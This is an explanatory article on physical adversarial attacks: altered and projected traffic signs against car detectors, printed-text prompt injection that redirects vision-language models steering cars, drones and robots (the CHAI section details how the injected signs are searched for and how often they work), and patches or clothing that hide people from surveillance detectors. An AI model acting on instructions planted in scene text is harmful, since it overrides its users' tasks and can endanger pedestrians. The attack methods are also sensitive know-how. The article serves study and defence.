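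Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether altered stop signs would make a car fail to stop. They printed the signs, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away and recorded how often each detector found them. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates and ran it ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At speeds where the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, none of the five pairings of attack and detector made it cross the stop line, even though the most successful pairing, RP2 against YOLO v2, averaged a 71.2% success rate across all distances.

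Much of that 71.2% was ordinary detector error. YOLO v2 did not find even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, so every miss at those distances counted as a success for the attack, though the attack had not caused it. At 10 to 15 metres, the detector found the altered sign in 76.2% of frames and the clean one in 71.3%. The attack made detection worse only within 10 metres.

That is usually too late. A car that travels at speed $v$ and slows at a rate $a$ needs this distance to stop:

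$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car braking hard at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. If the tracker is already tracking the sign at that distance, the car can still stop even if the detector then misses it. SIB hid the sign from YOLO v3 in about 62% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but the detector found it in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

The team then designed SysAdv, an attack method for the distances that matter. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the image with size $s = fL/D$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. The sign's image grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly as it gets close, so at constant speed the number of frames showing the sign at size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. SysAdv weights sizes by $1/s^2$, whereas earlier attacks weighted them equally. It also leaves out distances shorter than the braking distance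 or too long for the detector to find a clean sign.

The team tested six combinations of attack and speed in which the original attacks had never made the car run the sign. With SysAdv, the car ran it in 10% to 100% of trials, averaging about 70%. The weighting alone achieved about 20%, and the choice of distances alone about 28%. The earlier attacks evidently failed because they worked at the wrong distances, which a better-informed attacker can correct.

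The outcome also depends on how hard the car brakes, because a car that brakes gently has to start braking farther from the sign. Stopping from 35 mph takes about 20 metres at 6 m/s² and about 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². The original FTE attack never made the hard-braking car run the sign. The gently braking car ran it in 20% of tests with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

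A hiding attack works better at higher speeds because the detector has fewer frames in which to find the sign. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, put a SysAdv patch on a stop sign in a simulator and drove a car towards it at 20 to 40 km/h. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for a clean sign at every speed, but with the patch it missed more stops as the speed rose. Matching the patch's lightness to the surroundings weakened the attack, but at 40 km/h the car still missed more than half of its stops with the patch 60% of the way to a full match, and more than 10% with a full match.

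### Thirty tests on production cars

Wang and colleagues, a team that included everyone behind the 2023 simulations, later tested hiding attacks on four production cars. They do not say which four they used or which car gave which result, but they list five candidates: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

The tests used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits. One car recognised both, so there were five pairings of car and sign. The team tried the three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on each pairing. They built each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations, and drove past each altered sign three times.

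An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Drivers need to see a stop sign before they pass it, but a speed limit only as they pass it, because the new limit starts there. All four cars displayed every clean sign in every run, so ordinary errors cannot have inflated the results.

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The two successes, RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLO v5, both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for detectors that the attacks had not been built on. FTE had the highest success rate on such detectors, 89.8% in its own paper, but it failed against all four cars. Success on research detectors was therefore a poor predictor of success on these cars.

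The team tested under narrow conditions, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out an attack that works one time in ten. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the sales of five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four, so it holds only if each brand uses much the same system in all its cars. Map data cannot explain the failures, because the team had just put up the signs on a roof and they would not have been on any map.

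### Cars that store a sign

While investigating the low success rate, the team found a design they call spatial memorization. A car with this design stores a detected sign's type and position until it has driven past that position. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

To test whether a car keeps a sign stored after the sign is gone, the team parked the car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the display. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored in every run, even after a minute, while the fourth never did.

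| Car | Signs it recognises | Stores signs | Combinations tested | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | Yes | 12 | 2 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |

The team suggests that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed. There must be other reasons, because all six attacks also failed on the car without the memory, and the only car that any of them fooled has it. Differences between the carmakers' detectors and the substitutes probably matter too.

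### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

The memory affects hiding attacks and appearing attacks in opposite ways. If a car stores a sign after a single detection, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment at which the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose there are $m$ such moments, the attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $p_j$, and the moments are independent of one another. Then

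$$P_{\text{hiding}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j, \qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - p_j)$$

With ten moments and the same probability $p$ at each, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack on the whole approach | Appearing attack on the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |

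To have a 50% chance of succeeding over the whole approach, a hiding attack needs a success rate of 93.3% at each moment, while an appearing attack needs 6.7%. An average over frames does not show this difference. An attack that always works in the first half of the approach and never in the second averages 50%, whether it hides a sign or invents one. On a car with this memory, the hiding attack would always fail and the appearing attack would always succeed.

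Independence is a strong assumption, because consecutive frames show the same sign in almost the same light from almost the same place. If all ten frames were effectively identical, an attack would succeed in all of them or in none. Hiding and appearing would then be equally hard, and each would succeed over the whole approach as often as at a single moment, 90% of the time at $p = 0.9$ and 50% at $p = 0.5$. If the ten frames formed two independent groups of identical frames, hiding would succeed 81% of the time at $p = 0.9$ and 25% at $p = 0.5$, and appearing would succeed 99% and 75% of the time, respectively.

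Real approaches to a sign probably lie between these extremes. In the tests on production cars, each combination either always succeeded or always failed, which is consistent with strongly correlated frames but also with success rates close to 0 or 1 at every moment. Some of the difference between hiding and appearing attacks remains however correlated the frames are, because a hiding attack's overall success rate can't exceed its rate at its worst moment, and an appearing attack's can't fall below its rate at its best moment.

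The number of moments, $m$, depends on the car's speed. If a car can detect a sign over distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store the sign, then $m = d/(vt)$. With a distance of 30 metres and a storage time of one second, the shortest display in the memory test, there are about 2.7 moments at 25 mph, and a hiding attack with $p = 0.9$ succeeds 75% of the time. At 5 mph there are 13.4 moments, and the same attack succeeds 24% of the time. The slow speed on the car-park roof therefore made hiding attacks look weaker than they might be in traffic.

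### The earlier attacks, counted again

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to recalculate the success of earlier attacks. They measured each attack outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, then averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second. The table gives the success of the three hiding attacks, first on the detector each was built on and then averaged over six others.

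| Hiding attack | Own detector, per frame | Own detector, whole approach | Other detectors, per frame | Other detectors, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 falls so far because it hid the sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. On unfamiliar detectors, the three attacks average 12.6% over the whole approach, much closer to the 6.67% on production cars than to the 51.6% in the original papers. That supports the memory explanation, but the calculation assumes that moments are independent, and correlated frames would raise the 12.6%.

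For appearing attacks, the correction goes in the opposite direction. Counted by frames, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack when both had access to the detector. Over the whole approach, however, hiding succeeded in 45.1% of cases and appearing in 87.6%. On unfamiliar detectors, hiding succeeded in 12.4% and appearing in 64.2%.

The recalculation also changes how much some refinements help. SIB's nested patterns, for example, raised an appearing attack's per-frame success rate by about 22 percentage points, but they made almost no difference over the car's whole approach because the simpler poster already succeeded 98.2% of the time.

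The team did not try appearing attacks on production cars. The best evidence for such attacks is DiffSign's 97% success on two commercial systems, as the theory would predict. After each of those runs, Ma and colleagues moved the car away from the site and checked that it had cleared its memory, because a stored sign would otherwise have counted as a new success.

They also argue that DiffSign's false stop sign would succeed 100% of the time on a car with this memory, even though the detector reported it in only 47.8% of frames at night. With ten independent moments, the formula gives 99.8%. But they did not drive a production car past the picture at night. The real figure could be lower, because darkness affects all the frames of an approach alike and the moments may therefore not be independent.

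A single detection may be enough to show a sign on a dashboard, but not to make a car brake. In a driving simulator without a stored map of signs, Ma and colleagues found that DiffSign caused a needless stop in all ten runs, while SIB and both versions of NDD caused none. The main reason was distance. In an outdoor comparison, a detector recognised DiffSign's picture as a stop sign from as far as 30 metres, but SIB's poster only from about 15, which leaves a car little time to react.

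### Speed-limit signs on a test track

An attacker can also make a car misread the number on a speed-limit sign. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman tested this on a production car. Without access to the car's software, they trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs and used these to design perturbations in shades of grey that could pass for wear or sun damage.

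Printing full-size signs is slow and expensive, so the team first showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen. They photographed the screen from different angles at 7 to 15 metres and ran the pictures through a different classifier. To exclude ordinary errors, they counted only views in which that classifier identified the clean sign correctly. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of those views, and the team hand-picked the signs to print from these.

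The researchers drove the car past the printed signs for several laps of a track in the Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h and in changing light. The car reacted in one of four ways: it read the original speed limit, read the limit the researchers intended, showed nothing, or stopped recognising signs for about a minute. The researchers did not expect the last reaction and could not explain it. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in a minute and could miss several genuine signs.

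About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did caused the same reaction on almost every lap. This figure includes the one-minute failures but excludes cases in which the car showed nothing, which a test of hiding attacks would have counted as successes. It is compatible with the 6.67% for hiding attacks on newer cars because Morgulis and colleagues selected their signs from many candidates, attacked an older system, and had a different aim.

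An attacker has to fool the car from far away if it keeps its first reading of a sign, but in the last few metres before the sign if later readings replace earlier ones. Nobody outside the carmakers seems to have tested how cars handle this.

### What follows on the road

The harm a misread sign can do depends on how the car uses the reading. If the car only displays the sign, the driver can still see the real one through the windscreen. But drivers who have come to rely on the display may miss a stop sign, or drive too fast past a school, because the display is blank or wrong.

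The risk grows when the sign reading controls the car's speed. In 2020 the security company McAfee described tests on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers started with four stickers but eventually needed only a strip of black tape about two inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The car read the sign as 85 mph and cruise control began to accelerate towards that speed, but the driver braked well before the car reached it. At 85 mph a car needs about 120 metres to stop with hard braking, compared with 20 metres at 35 mph.

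This worked only on the first version of the cruise control, and only when the driver switched it on by tapping the lever twice. A newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car read the sign correctly, though the tests were brief. Mobileye replied that the tape could fool people too and that the system was meant to assist a human driver (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). The first point is partly fair for the tape, since a hurried driver might also misread the number, but less so for the other attacks, which rely on changes that people ignore.

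If a false stop sign makes a car brake, a driver following too closely may not react in time. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of a road by adding a stop sign to a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds. In an earlier experiment, they projected a speed-limit sign that made a Mobileye device give the driver the wrong limit, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. These phantoms are ordinary pictures of signs with no adversarial perturbation. The detector classifies them correctly, but the car treats them as real signs.

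How much a driver can correct depends on the level of automation. According to MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* (2026), production cars in Europe go no further than Level 2, where the car may steer and control its speed but the driver must supervise it constantly. An attentive driver can stop an unwanted acceleration, as McAfee's driver did. Sudden braking is harder to correct because it may be over before the driver understands it.

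A driverless taxi has no driver to notice a misread sign, but it has other information besides its reading of the sign. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign will still detect crossing traffic and brake. This makes a collision less likely, provided the car detects the other vehicle in time. Maps and other sensors can provide further checks. None of the tests on real cars measured how often a wrong reading would end in a crash.

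### Attacks, pranks and ordinary errors

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an attacker using an altered or invented sign to make a car act wrongly on a public road. Nassi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about physical attacks of this kind in 2020, in a passage quoted by Security Affairs. They thought that having to visit the scene and risk being identified deterred attackers, and warned that a hacked billboard or a drone with a projector would remove that risk. The record may be incomplete, because a strip of tape on a sign looks like vandalism and few people would report it as an attack on a car.

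People who want to disrupt driverless cars also have easier methods. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has stopped dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis by blocking them with his own car and putting traffic cones around them. The taxis treat cones as marking an area they must not enter, so they stay where they are. This is deliberate interference but not forced misclassification, because the cars correctly recognise real cones. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because the cars were not damaged.

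Cars also make such mistakes without an attacker. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger says that a Waymo taxi drove through the cones of a construction zone on a San Francisco highway and then sped up. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had tampered with the cones. A car's wrong action is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless an investigator can examine the sign or the camera's recording and, ideally, test the same system on a clean sign in the same place.

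## Signs whose words a driving model obeys

In the attacks described so far, a model classifies a sign and separate software decides how the car should respond. A vision-language model can do both jobs. It takes images and a written prompt as input and answers in text, so a developer can give it images from a car's cameras, ask what the car should do next, and pass the answer to the controls. Developers hope that such models will cope with situations nobody wrote a rule for, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten notice, but a model that can follow that notice can also follow one written by an attacker.

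### From a wrong class to a wrong decision

Printed words can cause ordinary misclassification. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, trace this to 2021, when researchers found that text laid over a picture could override CLIP's classification of it. They call this a typographic attack. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) applied the idea to driving models.

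Words on a sign can also act as instructions to a model. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model processes, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a car waiting at a crossing. Without the attackers' sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that the car should brake to avoid hitting pedestrians. With the sign in view, it answered that the car should turn left, although people were crossing there, and gave the traffic signals as its reason. It still identified the pedestrians and the other vehicles.

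That is a targeted evasion attack, but not misclassification in the strict sense, because the model did not assign any of the people or vehicles to a wrong class. A better pedestrian detector would therefore not have helped defend against it.

### How CHAI finds a sign that works

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where "embodied" means that the AI controls a physical machine. The team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, assumed a black-box attacker who can put up a sign but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker can also send test pictures to the same model and knows the prompt the vehicle's developer wrote for it. Assuming knowledge of the prompt is fairly generous to the attacker, though such prompts do leak.

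Simply holding up a command often fails. In one street scene, GPT-4o kept the car stationary despite a one-word sign telling it to go. When the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word, the model told the car to go. CHAI therefore searches for a sign $\pi$, meaning a wording and an appearance, that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^{t}\big]$$

Here $g$ pastes the sign into picture $I_i$, $f$ is the model's answer to the prompt $p$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of pictures in which the attack works.

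The search begins with the wording. A second language model proposes short commands. A program pastes each one into the pictures in plain, high-contrast colours and records how often the target model gives the wanted answer. The second model then uses these results to propose new commands. The team stopped at ten commands per task to save queries.

The next stage uses the cross-entropy method to choose a phrase and its colours together. The program draws random combinations, keeps the best performers and makes similar combinations more likely in the next round. For example, if each of the ten phrases starts with a probability of 10% and one phrase accounts for 6 of the 20 best combinations, the simplest version of the method raises that phrase's probability to 30%. The mathematics also allows for font, size and placement, but in these experiments the team varied only the wording and colours.

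Optimizing a sign over several pictures helps it work on new ones, just as averaging over many views does for patterns without words. In a task where a drone chooses a roof to land on, signs tailored to a single picture succeeded 84.4% of the time on the pictures they were made for, compared with 72.8% for a sign designed for many pictures. On new pictures, the tailored signs' success rate fell to 48.4%, while the general sign's stayed at about 71%.

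The wording matters most. The landing attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 6.3% of cases with well-chosen colours but a poor phrase, in 25.5% with phrases from the search in plain colours, and in 72.8% with both stages. Part of the rise from 25.5% to 72.8% may come from picking the best of the ten phrases, since the 25.5% seems to be an average over all of them.

### Three tasks, two models

Burbano and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5-8B, whose parameters anyone can download. In the driving task, a program called DriveLM gives the model pictures from six cameras and prompts it with a series of questions about the scene, then for an action. The researchers used real street photographs and added the sign digitally. In the landing task, the drone must land on either an empty roof or a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.

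The third task uses CloudTrack, a program that lets a drone search for an object. A detector finds the cars in view, and the vision-language model checks whether each one fits a description, here a Santa Cruz police car. When the researchers put the police department's name on an ordinary car, the model accepted it as the police car. This is misclassification in the strict sense, because the model misidentified the car.

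UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 81.8% for driving, 68.1% for drone landing and 95.5% for tracking. The paper's detailed results give the same figure for driving, but 72.8% for landing and at most 92.5% for tracking. The results below are for pictures not used in the search. The columns without a sign show how often the model gave the attacker's answer when no sign was present.

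| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, CHAI sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

In the driving task, the sign raised the rate of dangerous actions by about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 18 for InternVL, which often chose a dangerous action without any attack. Burbano and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's better reading of text. If they are right, a model can become easier to attack as it gets better at reading, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

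Commands written in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also made GPT-4o turn the car left, so passers-by might not understand a sign that the model acts on.

### A robot car in a corridor

To test printed signs, the researchers placed a small robot car behind another one, so that the right command was to stop. They then put a sign with an instruction to proceed either on the front car or beside the route. GPT-4o commanded the rear car to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the front car and 92.5% with it beside the route, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

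These rates come from photographs taken from different positions and in different light, so they measure the commands the model gave, not actual collisions. The team also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the model's answers steered the drone. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but flew to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs with one.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, got similar results with a different method and a small ground vehicle. Their attacker does not know what the user has asked the model to do. Overall, printed commands succeeded in 80% to 98% of navigation tests, depending on which of six models steered the vehicle. Success also varied with the object that carried the text. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 98% with a paper bag but 43% with a poster. The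 commands worked well only at close range. For GPT-4o, success fell from 93% at one metre to 82% at three and 36% at five, where volunteers could hardly read the text either.

A car would have to read such a sign from much further away. At 15 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 30 mph under hard braking, lettering has to be five times as tall as at three metres to look the same size. Lettering that large would not fit on a paper bag, but it would fit on a banner or a billboard.

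Neither team tested a production car. Ling and colleagues write that vision-language models are still too slow for a car's safety-critical controls and are used mainly to describe or explain the scene. That may be changing, since *DrivingBench* (2026) had general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla. CHAI's success rates can't be compared with the 6.67% for sign-hiding attacks on commercial cars, because those cars' sign readers classify signs and do not follow written commands.

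### Do newer models still follow the words?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later results are mixed. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that CHAI asks the model an open question, such as which action the vehicle should take. They also gave the model an explicit order, and text in the picture seldom overrode it across seven models. The most effective wording they tried on a GPT-4o image editor succeeded in 28.7% of cases. GPT-5 read the text well but mostly left it out of its plans.

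This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5 ignored useful notices too. The same team edited street photographs to illustrate both kinds of error. In one, a model told to drive ahead turned right because of an advertisement with the words "TURN RIGHT". In another, a model given a similar order drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The team also repeated CHAI's rooftop attack on a third model, Qwen, which chose the crowded roof.

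Samarakoon and colleagues photographed printed notes beside baskets of fruit and vegetables in a robot arm's workspace and asked three models where the arm should put an item. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Plain labels never worked, but notes disguised as system updates, operator overrides or safety notices succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on the first two models, depending on the user's command. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note, so the models had evidently read it correctly and given it too much weight.

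There seems to be no published test of CHAI's signs on a driving model from 2026, so the 81.8% is a poor guide to how such a model would behave. Tests of newer models have covered other tasks or other routes of attack. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) asks 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, where a photograph was taken, and gives examples of misleading text in the scene pulling the answer towards the place it named. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacks driving models that reason in writing before they choose a path, but it alters their text input, not the road scene. Most of the follow-up attacks listed in the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) ran in simulation or on experimental robots.

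A sign could also do harm without changing the model's decision. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses text in the scene to make a model reason longer, which delays the robot's response.

### Defences that have to leave real signs readable

The surest defence is to cover any text in the picture before the model receives it. When Samarakoon and colleagues used a program to do this, no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. Adding a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 0.3% on Gemini and zero on Qwen, but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. When the model instead checked its own plan against the user's command in a separate call, the rate was 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini.

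The robot could do the sorting task without reading anything, but a car has to read signs, and covering all text would hide "Road Closed" along with the attacker's sign. Chang and colleagues measured this tradeoff on the GPT-4o image editor. A filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped all the misleading ones, but it also kept the model from following any of the helpful ones.

Their own defence calls a model three times, first to write out all the text and symbols in the picture, then to judge whether they are a legitimate warning or an attempt to divert the task, and finally to make the plan. With this defence, misleading text succeeded on the image editor in less than 6% of cases for every type of wording tested, and the model followed helpful text in 81% to 100% of cases. The defence also gave the right answer in the two street scenes and the rooftop test.

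The defence has weaknesses that matter for a car. If the judge accepts a sign as a legitimate warning, the planner drops the user's order and acts on the sign alone, so an attacker who fools the judge gains complete control of the plan. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that text falsely announcing the end of the task remains a threat because the judge is itself a language model that reads the attacker's words. They did not run CHAI's search against the defended system, which would test whether a determined attacker could find wording that passes. The extra calls also take time. If each took one second, a car at 30 mph would travel about 27 metres during the two additional calls.

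UC Santa Cruz lists authentication among the team's plans, which would let a car accept only signs that prove their origin. Burbano and colleagues doubt that this can work on public streets, where a car may have to respond to a stranger directing traffic around an accident. They argue that the model should judge whether an instruction suits the vehicle's situation and task. GPT-4o's reasoning in the corridor shows how hard this is, because it included the risk of a collision and the model still chose to proceed. A separate emergency brake that reacts to obstacles and reads no text would not depend on that judgement. CHAI's success rates for driving are based on the model's commands before any such brake could act, so they probably overstate how often a sign would cause a crash in a car that has one.

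## Hiding people from cameras and changing whom they identify

Detecting a person and identifying them are separate tasks, and an attack on one may not affect the other. Someone who defeats only the face recognition still shows up as an unknown person. Defeating the detector may prevent any alarm, and it also prevents identification if the system looks for faces only inside the detector's boxes.

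### A patch that hides its holder

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) printed a square about 40 centimetres wide that kept the detector YOLOv2 from detecting the person holding it. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted objects that nearly always look the same, such as stop signs.

YOLOv2 divides a picture into a grid and makes five predictions for each cell. A prediction consists of a box, a score for each class and an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. To create the patch, a program changes its pixels to minimise

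$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first two terms make the patch fit for printing and filming:

$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|, \qquad L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{p} \sqrt{v_p^2 + h_p^2}$$

$L_{\text{nps}}$ is a simpler non-printability score than the one in RP2. It adds up the distance from each pixel's colour $p$ to the nearest colour $c$ that the printer can produce. $L_{\text{tv}}$, the total variation, combines each pixel's differences from the next pixel vertically ($v_p$) and horizontally ($h_p$), so a checkerboard scores high and a gentle blend of colours scores low.

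The last term, $L_{\text{obj}}$, is the highest objectness score in the picture. The program uses the maximum because a single remaining box is enough to reveal a person. If three boxes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the program first lowers the 0.9 and starts lowering the second score only when the first has fallen to 0.6.

The program first runs YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians to draw a box around each person, so nobody has to label the photographs. It pastes the patch at a fixed place in each box, randomly changing the patch's angle, size, brightness and contrast and adding some noise, which is a simple form of expectation over transformation. It then runs the detector on the altered photographs and uses the gradient to adjust the patch, leaving the detector's parameters unchanged.

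Thys and colleagues compared three patches, each of which lowered a different score, with a patch of random noise:

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the class score times the objectness score | 39.31% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.46% |

The detector scores 100% on the clean pictures by definition, because the team used its output on those pictures as the correct answers. The noise patch hid about one person in eight merely by covering part of the body, so the fair baseline for the best patch is the 87.14% of people still detected with the noise patch.

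Attacks on the class score tend to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch that lowered both scores came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector scored its teddy-bear class above its person class. Such a patch is less likely to fool a detector that has no class for teddy bears.

All these figures come from patches pasted into photographs. The team also filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it generally worked if it was in the right position, but gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to detectors with very different designs, such as Faster R-CNN.

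### Why people are harder targets than signs

People differ in size, skin colour and clothing, look different from the front and the back, and appear almost anywhere, whereas a stop sign is a flat red octagon that usually stands beside a road. People also bend and turn, which distorts anything printed on their clothes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) adds that a system may recognise people by their gait as well as their face, and that a site may have several cameras with different resolutions and angles. A pattern that works for one camera may therefore fail for another.

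In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how poorly the 2019 patch works in such conditions. Three people wore printed posters of either that patch or a new one, and the researchers ran YOLOv2 on the videos. The table gives the attack success rate in six of the eight conditions they tested.

| Condition | 2019 patch | DePatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres from the camera | 12.0% | 70.4% |
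| 3 metres | 59.3% | 89.8% |
| 4.5 metres | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| A tenth of the patch covered | 1.9% | 88.9% |
| Both hands in front of the patch | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| Outdoors | 25.0% | 56.8% |
| Average of all eight conditions | 12.5% | 80.1% |

Cheng and colleagues blame what they call self-coupling. A program that optimises the whole patch at once produces parts that work only together, so damage to one part can disable the rest. To prevent this, they divide the patch into blocks and make a random 20% to 50% of them transparent at each optimisation step. The remaining blocks have to fool the detector without the missing ones, so each becomes somewhat effective by itself.

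The 80.1% success rate overstates how well the new patch hides someone. Cheng and colleagues counted a frame as a success if the detector's score was too low or its box was in the wrong place. They acknowledge that their patch sometimes produces misplaced boxes, which can still alert a guard.

### Clothes for someone who is walking

A patch on the chest does little for a camera behind the wearer, so later attacks cover whole garments. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, simulated a walking figure in moving cloth and optimised the pattern over whole video clips. If $L(x_t)$ is the detector's score for the person in frame $t$, the loss for a clip is

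$$L_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t} w_t L(x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma L(x_t)}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L(x_k)}}$$

The weights $w_t$ emphasize the frames in which the person is easiest to detect. With $\gamma = 2$, the value the team used, a frame with a score of 0.9 counts about five times as much as one with a score of 0.1.

The team printed the clothes and filmed 200 clips. The detector missed the wearer in an average of 86.2% of frames, but throughout only 39.6% of clips. If one detection is enough to raise an alarm, hiding a person, like hiding a sign, has to work at every moment. If detections at different moments were independent, an 86.2% chance of being missed would fall to 39.6% after about six moments, although the whole-clip test was also slightly stricter. When the researchers optimised single frames instead of clips, the detector missed the wearer in 71.3% of frames and throughout only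 4.2% of clips.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built clothing from small tiles, which a program shapes and arranges to look like ordinary camouflage. In simulation, the clothing hid people from YOLOv5 in 97.5% of cases. The 2019 patch hid them in 12.6%, no better than unoptimised random camouflage at 12.8%. Two other earlier patterns reached 96.9% and 97.2% when repeated over the whole outfit, so the main advantage of the tiles is that they look more natural. In physical tests, the printed clothing worked more than 90% of the time from most angles.

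Distance reduces the benefit of the optimised AdvTiles pattern more than it reduces the success rate. In simulation, AdvTiles succeeded 95.9% of the time at 3 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres. Random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2% over the same distances, because small figures are harder to detect whatever they wear. The optimised pattern therefore added 79 percentage points over random camouflage at 3 metres and only 29 at 9 metres.

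Some patterns that hide the wearer also make the detector report people who are not there. With AdvReal, one of the repeated patterns, recall was 2.8% and precision 8.4%. For every 1,000 people in the pictures, the detector correctly found 28 and reported about 300 more where there was nobody. AdvTiles caused about 75 false reports per 1,000 people. An intruder in such clothing might therefore still set off an alarm, and a guard who looked at the picture would see them.

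### Detectors the attacker has not seen

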